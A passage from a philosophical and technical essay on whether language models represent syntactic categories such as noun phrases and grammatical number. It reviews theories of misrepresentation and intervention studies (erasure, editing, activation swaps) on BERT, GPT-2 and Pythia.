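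The same procedure can help to show whether the probe or the model is at fault when a probe disagrees with the annotators, provided that we look at the model's output as well:

| Probe's reading | Model's output | Effect of shifting the state to the annotators' label | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | output improves | the model's state |
| wrong | right | no improvement | the probe, or the choice of label |
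| right | wrong | (nothing to shift) | later processing |

*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) applies a related method to sentence structure instead of number. It alters BERT's state at the position of a missing verb so that the state wrongly indicates that the verb is inside a relative clause. If BERT uses this information, it should make more agreement errors when the nouns inside and outside the clause differ in number. Such errors would show that a wrong state can cause wrong predictions. To show that a wrong state caused an error the model made without intervention, researchers have to correct the state.

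Harding treats the possibility of error as a criterion for representation, but Millière and Buckner treat the fourth step only as a diagnostic. The step presupposes that the state is supposed to carry the subject's number, and a theory of content has to supply that standard. They cite David Chalmers, who points out that a good theory of content must allow for error but that this requirement doesn't tell us what the content is. In the example, the state might represent the number of the coming verb rather than the subject's. The subject and verb have the same number in correct English, so shifting the state to "singular" should produce "is" on either interpretation.

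In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) drops the error criterion. For Yetman, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state is part of the mechanism behind that behaviour. Harding wants misrepresentation to explain a model's failures. Yetman replies that a system can fail with an accurate representation or succeed with an inaccurate one. Someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, and a driver who uses only the highways will do fine with a map that gets everything else wrong.

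The examples show that we can't infer misrepresentation from failure alone. But the second example depends on the map being wrong about the other streets, even though the driver never notices, and a map can represent those streets only if it can be wrong about them. Yetman has therefore given us a reason not to measure error by performance, but we still need another account of what makes a state wrong.

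Yetman's other objection, that Harding defines representation relative to one task, is more useful here. A map of Toronto, for example, helps with any route through the city. The category of noun phrase in linguistics likewise matters for verb agreement, what a pronoun can refer to and where a phrase can appear. A class of states that affected only the choice between "is" and "are" would have a much narrower role.

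### Noun phrase, or noun phrase or clause?

Error is hard to explain because a state's causes can't by themselves make it wrong. Suppose a state in a frog's brain is usually caused by flies but occasionally by bees. If the state is about whatever causes it, its content is "fly or bee", and it is correct both times. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue about interpreting AI models, applies it to a state that normally occurs for horses but also occurs when a cow walks past at night. The correlations fit "horse, or cow at night" better than "horse", even though we want to say that the state misrepresents the cow as a horse.

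Noun phrases raise the same problem. Suppose a class of states occurs for noun phrases like "the noise" and also for clauses like "leaving early" in "Leaving early annoyed her". One researcher says the states represent noun phrases, so the model misrepresents "leaving early". Another says they represent "noun phrase or clause", so the model makes no error in either case. A probe can't settle this, because they agree about which states occur when and disagree only about which cases count as errors.

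We could apply Harding's test for misrepresentation by shifting the state for "leaving early" towards "clause". If the task is to choose the next word in "Leaving early ___ rude", the model probably already prefers "is" to "are", so the shift has little to improve and might make the choice worse. The state wasn't wrong for this task. But if the task is to continue "leaving", a model that treats it as an ordinary noun might choose "of the party" instead of "the party", and the shift should help. The verdict depends on the task, which Harding lets the researcher choose.

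### What training selects for

The usual way to make the verdict independent of the researcher is to appeal to function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals with hearts survived, so pumping is its function. A heart that stops still has this function but fails to perform it. Similarly, a state could have the function of occurring for noun phrases and sometimes fail to perform it. In language models, training takes the place of evolution. It repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the correct next word more probable, so mechanisms that help with prediction tend to persist. Millière and Buckner think this creates strong pressure on a model's states to track the syntactic roles of words.

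This explains how error is possible, but it may not give the answer the first researcher wanted. Subjects like "leaving early" also occur in the training text, and grouping them with singular noun phrases would have helped the model predict the right verb. The history of selection then supports "possible subject" as the content, in which case the model made no mistake.

Examples from biology are no easier to settle. Williams, following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, holds that a frog's task is to catch flies or food, because catching them preserved its habit of snapping at small black flying things. On Neander's account, which Goldstein and Levinstein describe, a toad's state represents small, dark, moving objects, so a toad that snaps at an inedible one has not misperceived it. Both accounts appeal to selection, but they differ on which cases are errors.

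A more basic objection is that training rewards good predictions, not correct parses. One speaker in the dialogue points out that, by its own standard, a language model is doing a good job of predicting the next token, even if an outside observer thinks it has misrepresented something. Williams makes a similar point about facts. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and most people still wrote "Warsaw", a model trained only to predict text would succeed by answering "Warsaw".

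For grammar, the two standards can conflict, as in the sentence "The old man the boats", where "man" is a verb. After "The old man", a model that reads from left to right predicts best by treating the three words as a noun phrase and expecting a verb. Its state is then the best available basis for prediction but corresponds to the wrong parse of the sentence. The state is in error if its function is to track the actual structure, but not if its function is to support good predictions. Some philosophers who accept that its function is to track structure would still deny that this is misrepresentation, because the mechanism worked normally and only the input was misleading.

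Training rewards a language model for prediction, but Millière and Buckner deny that this means the model does nothing but predict. They call that inference the redescription fallacy. Natural selection favors only survival and reproduction, yet hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helps organisms survive and reproduce. Similarly, a model state could acquire the function of tracking noun phrases because tracking them helps the model predict words.

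The objection therefore limits syntactic functions but doesn't rule them out. Training favours tracking a linguist's category only as far as this improves prediction, and it favours a different category where that one is more useful. Williams argues that human ratings can give a chatbot the task of producing true answers, but further training on such ratings would hardly change this limit, because raters judge the answers and not how the model parses sentences.

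Some accounts of error don't depend on the past. A commenter on the dialogue proposes that a "horse" state is mistaken if it leads to bad predictions, for example about what we will see when we point a torch at the animal. By this standard, the state for "The old man" is mistaken, because the model predicts a verb and the next word is "the". The state for "leaving early" is not mistaken if the model correctly predicts what follows. Buckner has proposed that a state is about whatever the system's own error correction would make it better at indicating over time. That is easy to apply during training, but it is less clear what would correct the errors once the weights are fixed.

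### Whether the model exploits the match with the tree

Williams looks for content in the relations between states rather than in what causes each state. A standard example is the set of cells in a rat's brain that are each most active in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to excite one another, so the connections between the cells match the layout of the surroundings. Some models of route planning use this match to find the shortest path. Distances between word vectors could represent a syntax tree in a similar way.

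Such matches are easy to find, so Williams requires that the system exploit them. This involves two conditions:

- **Causal sensitivity.** Later processing must respond to the relation. If the neurons in a brain differed slightly in colour, their colours might happen to match something in the environment, but no process in the brain responds to them.
- **Success relevance.** The system must do better because of the match. Distances between states in a frog's brain might match the distances between some asteroids, but the frog doesn't catch more flies as a result.

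For the structural probe to have found a representation, the later layers would have to respond to the distances between words, and the model would have to predict better because those distances match the syntax tree. Changing one word's state and seeing a different output wouldn't show this, since the model might be responding to that state alone. Williams's example of sensitivity to a relation comes from Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who found that adding the vector that took a model from "Poland" to "Warsaw" also took it from "China" to "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so this is at most part of the mechanism.

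A model's geometry can also match one structure only because it matches another. Williams therefore proposes adjusting the geometry to fit each candidate structure more closely, separately for each, and checking which adjustment improves the model's performance most. For syntax, we could compare UD trees, SUD trees and simple patterns of which words occur together. If the model was trained only on prediction, we should measure performance by the probability it gives to the words that actually follow, not by its agreement with a treebank.

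A study of place names by Chen and colleagues comes close to this design. Moving states away from a city's true coordinates made models much worse at naming its country, while moving them towards the coordinates helped only a little. But as Williams notes, the study tested only one correspondence, so it can't rule out that another would have mattered more.

Noun phrases could meet these conditions if the model relied on the words of a phrase lying close together in the relevant subspace. This would be evidence about an arrangement of several states, which suits phrases better than a label on each word does. But it wouldn't show what category a phrase belongs to. "The noise" and "leaving early" are both units, and distances that correctly group the words of each don't show whether the two units are of the same kind. Goldstein and Levinstein raise the general problem that different sets of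 things can share a structure, so structure alone doesn't determine which of them a system represents.

### One cause behind many sentences

Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge, which Budding applies to language models, concerns rules rather than the content of single states. A system knows a rule tacitly only if there is a common cause behind everything the rule covers. This is more than conforming to the rule, which requires only behaviour that fits it, but less than knowing it explicitly, as a program with a written list of rules does.

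Quine objected to Chomsky's earlier version of the idea on the grounds that many different sets of rules fit the same behaviour, so nothing shows which set a speaker follows. Budding proposes intervening to find out. If we change a common cause, all the answers that depend on it should change together, whereas changing one memorised answer should leave the rest unchanged.

Davies doubted that neural networks could have tacit knowledge, because inputs of the same kind would need to share a property that sends them through a common mechanism, and a network gives "coffee" different patterns of activity in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that this requirement is too strict for language models, and that similar inputs only need to have nearby vectors.

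A drawback of that change is that nearness isn't transitive and so doesn't define a class. The change may also be unnecessary, since very different states can lie on the same side of a linear probe's boundary. If the model's later layers respond to that boundary, the states on one side of it share a property of the kind Davies wanted. The common mechanism could then detect exactly the probe's equivalence class, though we would need interventions to show that it does.

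Budding's evidence is about facts rather than grammar. Meng and colleagues edited a model so that its outputs placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the change usually carried over to paraphrases without affecting unrelated facts. Budding calls this evidence preliminary, partly because later researchers found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well. The method may therefore change the model's outputs without locating their common cause.

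The equivalent experiment for noun phrases would bear directly on the disjunction problem. A model that writes "is" after both "the noise" and "leaving early" could be using one rule for singular noun phrases and another for clauses, or a single rule for both. We could find the mechanism behind the verb choice after "the noise", alter it, and see whether the choice after "leaving early" changes too. If it does, the model has one rule for subjects, and "noun phrase" is the wrong name for the grouping that rule uses. If the verb choice changes only after noun phrases, the linguist's category fits this pattern better, but we would have to repeat the experiment for objects, pronouns and other patterns.

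Such a result wouldn't show that any state is about noun phrases. Davies requires that we can describe the system's inputs and outputs as meaningful, but not that the common cause itself have content. Tacit knowledge is therefore compatible with Adger's view that linguistic structures aren't about anything. A model could tacitly know a rule for noun phrases, in Davies's sense, without having a state that could misrepresent a noun phrase.

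## What happens when the probed states are changed

Harding's criterion of use, Williams's conditions on exploitation and Davies's common causes all call for interventions on a model's activation states. Interventions also let us group states using the model's later layers instead of a probe.

### Grouping states by their effects

Choose one layer and one word in a sentence. Let F(c, h) be the model's output when the state at that point is h and everything else comes from the context c. Two states h and h′ are equivalent for the model when, for every context c,

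F(c, h) = F(c, h′)

If two model states are equivalent, we can swap one for the other without changing the model's later behaviour. This definition resembles the one that groups expressions by the contexts they fit, and it gives an equivalence relation for the same reason.

If two states are equivalent only when they lead to exactly the same word probabilities in every context, nearly every state is in a class of its own, because even a tiny change to a state slightly alters some word's probability. If we ignore small differences, the relation is no longer transitive. We can avoid both problems by looking at a single choice, such as whether the model gives "is" or "are" the higher probability. Two states are then equivalent when they lead to the same choice in every context, though they may still differ for other choices.

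A probe can label all of a model's states correctly and still use a different rule from the model. Suppose each state is a pair of numbers, and the state for the subject noun is (2, 5) in "The keys to the cabinet" and (−3, −1) in "The key to the cabinet". The probe labels a state "plural" when the first number is above zero, while the model's later layers make "are" more likely when the second number is above zero. Both rules sort these two states correctly. Given (−3, 5), the probe would answer "singular" but the later layers would make "are" more likely. If no sentence produces a state like that, the probe's accuracy can't reveal the difference.

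In this example, we can add any amount to the first number without affecting the verb. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "behavioral null-space" for the set of changes that leave the output the same. If a probe's grouping matches the model's, a change to the state alters the verb exactly when it crosses the probe's boundary. Such a match would show that the model's later layers draw the same distinction as the probe, at least for the choice of verb.

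### Erasing, editing and swapping

Researchers mainly use three kinds of intervention. Applied to "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are", they work as follows:

- To erase number, we train a linear probe to read it and then remove the part of the state that lies along the probe's direction θ. The new state is h − (h·θ / θ·θ)θ. The probe can no longer separate singular from plural, and a model that relies on this direction should start to confuse "is" and "are".
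- To edit the state counterfactually, we push it across the probe's boundary, so that the probe's label becomes "singular". The model should switch to "is".
- To swap activations, we also run the model on "The key to the cabinet" and copy the state for "key" into the place of the state for "keys". This carries over everything else that differs between the two states, so researchers often copy only the position along one direction a of length 1. If b is the original state and s the source, the new state is b + (s·a − b·a)a.

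With the states from the example, and the probe's direction (1, 0) as both θ and a, the results are:

| Intervention | New state for "keys" | Probe's label | Model's verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 5) | plural | are |
| Erasure | (0, 5) | (on the boundary) | are |
| Counterfactual edit | (−2, 5) | singular | are |
| Swap along the probe's direction | (−3, 5) | singular | are |
| Swap of the whole state | (−3, −1) | singular | is |

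Only the last intervention changes the verb, because the model doesn't use the first number. The same pattern in a real model would suggest that an accurate probe had found a direction the model doesn't use.

### Erasing number from BERT

*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) tested erasure on BERT by having it fill in missing verbs in sentences from Wikipedia. In "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies", BERT succeeds if it gives "goes" a higher probability than "go", despite the nearby plural "keys".

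Removing one direction isn't enough, since others may still carry number. Lasri and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on what remained, removed its direction as well, and repeated this until no linear probe could recover number. For nouns in BERT's twelve layers, this took between 22 and 70 of the 768 directions. They erased number either from the subject noun or from the position of the missing verb:

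| Layer | Fall in accuracy after erasure at the noun (points) | Fall after erasure at the missing verb (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 1 |
| 5 | 29 | 0 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |

Removing the same number of random directions from any of these layers lowered accuracy by at most one point. BERT therefore uses the number information that the probes found, first at the noun and later at the verb. Much of this information passes from the noun to the verb through other words. Accuracy fell by about 10% when Lasri and colleagues blocked attention from the verb to the noun, and by up to 40% when they blocked attention from every word to the noun.

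The experiment also shows that a probe can separate states that are roughly equivalent for BERT's choice of verb. A linear probe could read a noun's number almost perfectly at every layer, but from layer 9 onwards, erasing number from the noun made no difference to that choice. An erasure can have no effect even when the model uses the information, though. At layer 7, the position of the missing verb already carried number, but erasing it there didn't affect the choice because later layers could restore it from other words.

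A more important difference concerns nouns and verbs. One linear probe could read number from both, so it puts plural nouns and plural verbs in a single class. But erasing the verb-number directions from nouns did no harm, and neither did erasing the noun-number directions at the verb's position. BERT uses separate codes for the two, so a probe trained on both groups together states that BERT treats differently.

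### Editing a parse in GPT-2

In *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022) edited sentence structure instead of number. They used unfinished sentences such as "Even though the band left the party", where "the party" can be the object of "left" or the subject of a new clause, as in "Even though the band left the party went on".

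Eisape and colleagues compared three designs for probes that predict the steps of a parser that reads from left to right. At each step, the parser either links two words, in one direction or the other, or moves on to the next word. The first design computes the steps from the structural probe's distances and depths. The second feeds the states of the two words into a small neural network. The third uses the states of all the preceding words and keeps no list of words that still need a link.

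To edit a state, they repeatedly moved it a small distance in the direction that most increases the probe's probability for a chosen parse:

h′ = h + ε ∇P(parse | h)

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of steepest increase, and ε is the step size. If GPT-2 uses what the probe detects, editing the state towards "new clause" should make "went on" more probable.

With the neural-network probe, the edits worked as predicted at several layers of GPT-2 and the larger GPT-2 XL. The effect was strongest at layer 2 of GPT-2, where continuations like "went on" became about eight times as probable. The paper also gives this increase as 3 nats, which would be a factor of about 20. Two sets of control continuations, which fit both parses or neither, didn't behave as predicted, and Eisape and colleagues call the effects small in absolute terms.

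Edits based on the other two probes did not steer GPT-2 in the expected way. One of these probes was built on Hewitt and Manning's distances, so this experiment doesn't support the idea that GPT-2 uses those distances when it predicts words. The edits could also have failed because of how the probe turns distances into parsing steps. The successful edits change what "the party" attaches to but not whether it is a noun phrase, since it is one on both parses.

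### One direction for several constructions

In "I know who the man likes", the word "who" is the object of "likes" although it comes before the verb. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "likes" the gap. Many theories treat questions, relative clauses and several other constructions as cases of the same dependency. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler–Gap Constructions*, tested whether language models also treat them this way.

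They used three Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and pairs of sentences such as these:

| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded question | I know who the man liked (.) | I know that the man liked (him) |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked (.) | It was clear that the man liked (the boy) |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked (was) | The boy and the man liked (him) |

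The brackets show the continuation the model should predict. Boguraev and colleagues swapped states along a single direction, a, using the formula above. They found a by distributed alignment search (DAS), which leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the direction until the swap produces the source sentence's continuation. Each search used 400 sentences, and each test used 400 others. In the strictest version, they trained the direction on six constructions and tested it on a seventh.

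The swaps still worked on the held-out construction. In single-clause sentences, they had a significantly larger effect at every position than either of two controls. One control was subject–verb agreement over a similar distance. The other had the same continuations, a full stop or "him", but the choice depended on whether the verb takes an object. The direction therefore carries more than a preference for a full stop. Kumon and Yanaka's *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* also found a localised mechanism shared by different filler–gap constructions.

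The model's grouping only partly follows the linguist's. Swaps worked less well between "who" and "what" sentences, although the two have the same structure. They worked better between constructions with more in common. At the filler position, the score averaged 1.15 between constructions that shared none of the properties Boguraev and colleagues considered, and having the same kind of filler added 0.75. Directions found in frequent constructions tended to work in others, and rare constructions tended to benefit from them. A direction found in single-clause sentences lost most of its effect at the first verb of a two-clause sentence and only partly regained it by the second, whereas many theories predict the same treatment in both.

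The fillers in these sentences are noun phrases, so each gap marks a missing noun phrase. The experiment therefore bears more directly on phrases than the work on number does. But an object can also be a clause, as in "I know that he left". The test sentences contain no clausal fillers, so the experiment can't distinguish a class for missing noun phrases from a class for missing objects.

### Units that kinds of agreement share

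Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) covered many more constructions in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, but with a cruder intervention. They used BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair differ in one grammatical point, and a model succeeds if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability.

The study examined single numbers in the activation state, called units. For each of the 67 phenomena, it selected the 1% of units whose activity differed most reliably between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. When units were selected separately from two halves of the data, the two sets overlapped by 63 to 95%, compared with about 1% for randomly chosen units.

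Next, they set the selected units to zero and tested the models on sentences they hadn't used for the selection. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points across seven models, compared with 1.7 points for random units. The drop ranged from 20.9 points for Gemma to 0.8 for DeepSeek, so the causal evidence is strong for some models and almost absent for others.

Most of the groups into which BLiMP sorts its phenomena shared few units. Agreement was the exception:

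| Kind of agreement | Example | Overlap within this kind | With other kinds of agreement | With other phenomena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | these dogs | 68.9% | 22.1% | 8.2% |
| Subject and verb | the dogs sleep | 40.3% | 23.2% | 6.8% |
| Pronoun and antecedent | the women saw themselves | 23.1% | 15.3% | 5.7% |

The pattern makes it unlikely that these units respond to any ungrammatical sentence, since they would then overlap just as much with the units for the other phenomena. Meaning may still contribute to the overlap. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected units using sentences in which a substituted noun or verb changed only the meaning, the overlap with the agreement units was 13.3%, close to the 15.3% for pronouns.

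"These dogs" shows agreement within a noun phrase, while "the dogs sleep" shows agreement between a noun phrase and a verb. Units used for both fit the category "agreement" better than "noun phrase". Even for agreement, Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe their analysis as mainly correlational. They disabled the units for each phenomenon but did not test how much the shared units contribute to all three kinds of agreement.

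### Probe scores and grammatical performance

If models rely on the syntax that probes extract, we might expect models with better probe scores to make fewer grammatical errors. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they trained three syntax probes on the Penn Treebank. Two were versions of the structural probe, and the third predicts which word each word depends on. They then fitted a straight line to the 32 results,

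BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score + error

where β₁ is the gain in accuracy that goes with a better probe score.

| Probe | β₁ | p-value | Variation explained (adjusted R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 4.9% |
| Orthogonal structural | 0.127 | 0.157 | 3.5% |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | none |

In the first row, a probe score 10 points higher goes with a BLiMP accuracy only 1.3 points higher. Each p-value is the chance of a slope at least this far from zero if the two scores were unrelated, and none of the three is low enough to rule that out.

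When Agarwal and colleagues tested each group of phenomena separately, only pronoun agreement showed a significant relation, and only for the two structural probes. They doubt even this relation. A control probe, trained only to recover how similar two words are in meaning, predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, so predicting accuracy on one phenomenon need not involve syntax.

They also looked at the links that matter for particular sentences. To choose between "donate" and "donates" in "The guests who conceal every waiter donate", a model seemingly needs to connect the verb with "guests". In three of four difficult sets of sentences, the probe's success in finding the crucial link matched the model's success in choosing correctly in only 40 to 60% of cases for most models. Unrelated successes would match about as often. If the probe and the model were each right 60% of the time, independently,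 they would match in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases.

These results refute the use of a probe's score as a measure of how well a model handles grammar. They don't settle whether models use the probed states, although Agarwal and colleagues say that their finding "preempts" this question. Every model could depend on its syntactic states even if small differences in how well a linear probe reads them were unrelated to performance. Similarly, among cars with fuel in the tank, the amount of fuel doesn't predict their speed, but draining the tank stops all of them. The models' overall BLiMP scores also ranged only from about 78 to 86%, which makes any relation harder to detect.

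The mismatch on individual links is harder to explain away, because it concerns the same sentences in the same model. The model might hold the link in a form the probe can't read, or it might choose the verb without using such a link. Either way, the distances the structural probe reads would not determine the verb. This fits the failure of the distance-based edits in GPT-2, and it doesn't conflict with the findings about number in BERT, which concern a different property and a different probe.

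### From causal effect to representation

A successful intervention may have changed more than its target. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) compared several methods and found that stronger interventions generally control the target property more completely but disturb other properties more. Weak interventions can leave the target property partly intact. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that probes can often recover a supposedly erased property from later layers.

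Lasri and colleagues partly address this worry by removing random directions, which shows that removing a few dozen directions isn't harmful in itself. But a random direction is unlikely to carry anything correlated with number. Their better control removes the noun directions from verb states and the verb directions from noun states. These directions do carry grammatical information, yet removing them in the wrong place does no harm. Neither control rules out that the noun directions also carry some related property, such as whether the noun refers to a group.

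Another worry is that interventions create states the model never produces. Suppose a model's states for singular nouns fill a circle of radius 5 around (0, 0). The points (5, 0) and (0, 5) are both on its edge, but combining the first number of (5, 0) with the second number of (0, 5) gives (5, 5), which is about 7.1 from the centre and so outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that such mixtures leave the natural range of states for almost any shape, and they measured departures from that range in three common intervention methods, including DAS.

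Whether a departure from the model's normal states matters depends on what the later layers do with the new state. A departure in the behavioural null-space doesn't change the output, so it is harmless for claims about the output. A harmful departure activates a pathway that normal text never activates, so the intervention gives the right answer through the wrong mechanism. Makelov and colleagues constructed an example of this, but other researchers dispute how often it happens in practice.

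Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for such cases in agreement sentences like "The keys near the cabinet". After each successful intervention, they reran the model while keeping the later units within their ranges from normal runs with the same output. If the answer then disappeared, it had depended on abnormal activity. This happened in at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and two Pythia models, but in about 30% of successes in Qwen2.5-7B for a version of DAS that was barred from the directions the model most plausibly uses.

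The Pythia result is somewhat reassuring about Boguraev and colleagues' swaps, which used DAS on the same two models, among others. But Liu and Chen also planted hidden pathways in the models and found that DAS tended to use them. When these pathways produced visibly abnormal activity, 81 to 100% of DAS's successes on a task with "he" and "she" came mostly through them. Liu and Chen did not test filler–gap sentences with the planted pathways, and their method is unreliable when every unit stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

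Interventions can also be criticised as trivial. Grant and colleagues cite a proof by Sutter and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, a flexible enough nonlinear map can align any network with any algorithm. An intervention through such a map would succeed whatever the network had learned. A single linear direction that works on new sentences and constructions is much less flexible, for the same reason that a linear probe is less flexible than a large network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise says that the value of swapping depends on whether it generalises across words, sentence patterns and distracting nouns.

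Even a flawless intervention shows only that a state has a certain effect. A bicycle chain carries movement from the pedals to the wheel, and cutting it stops the bicycle, but the chain doesn't represent pedalling. For Adger this is no objection, because what matters is which operations a state takes part in, and interventions test that. Someone who follows Devitt or Rey needs a further reason to say that the state has content.

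### Millière's case

Millière offers such a reason by combining several experiments. Together, Millière argues, they meet the three conditions of information, use and misrepresentation, so interventions "go a long way" towards establishing that language models represent syntactic features. Probes recover grammatical number from the states, and erasing it makes agreement worse, as in BERT. In a 2018 experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues, correcting the states of a recurrent network repaired some of its agreement errors.

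Other results support the second condition. Millière reports that the edits to BERT's relative-clause information changed its choice of verb form in line with the rules of English. Marks and colleagues found that fewer than 100 components account for much of Pythia-70M's agreement behaviour. These components detect the subject's number, detect the start of an intervening phrase or clause, and carry the number past it. *What can language models tell us about language?* (Futrell, 2026) describes a vector for "plural" that changes the verb when researchers add it to an English subject noun, and that also works in other languages.

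This is strong evidence that some models use number in a general way. The evidence for misrepresentation is weaker, because it comes from a different kind of network than the one in which Lasri and colleagues showed that number is used. Harding's criteria apply to particular states in a particular model, so meeting one condition in BERT and another in a recurrent network doesn't establish a representation in either. The corrections also leave open whether the state concerned the subject or the coming verb. In summarizing the experiments, Millière is more cautious than "a long way" suggests, and calls them "preliminary evidence" for claims about representation.

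### From number to noun phrases

Agreement gives only indirect evidence about noun phrases. In "The keys to the cabinet are", a linguist would say that the whole subject phrase is plural. But a model could get the verb right by finding the noun "keys" and passing on its number, without any state or arrangement of states that stands for the phrase. The components in Pythia-70M suggest that the model does more than this, because they have to detect where an intervening phrase begins. But they could detect that from words such as "to" and "that".

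Subjects like "the key and the lock" would be a better test. The verb has to be "are" although neither noun is plural, so the plural belongs to the whole phrase. If a swap between "the key and the lock" and "the keys" left the verb unchanged, and a swap with "the key" changed it, the model would be grouping whole phrases by number. That would leave open whether "leaving early" falls into the same class as "the noise". None of these intervention studies tests that, and Chen and Chin, who swapped main verbs, measured only how the distances between later words shifted.

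Noun phrases are also harder to intervene on than number. "Key" and "keys" differ in little besides number, so swapping their states changes little else. Hardly any two sentences differ only in whether a word belongs to a noun phrase. "The old man slept" and "The old man the boats" come close, and in BERT, which uses the words on both sides, we could copy the state for "man" from one sentence to the other. But "man" is a noun in the first sentence and a verb in the second, so this swap would change its part of speech as well as the phrase around it.
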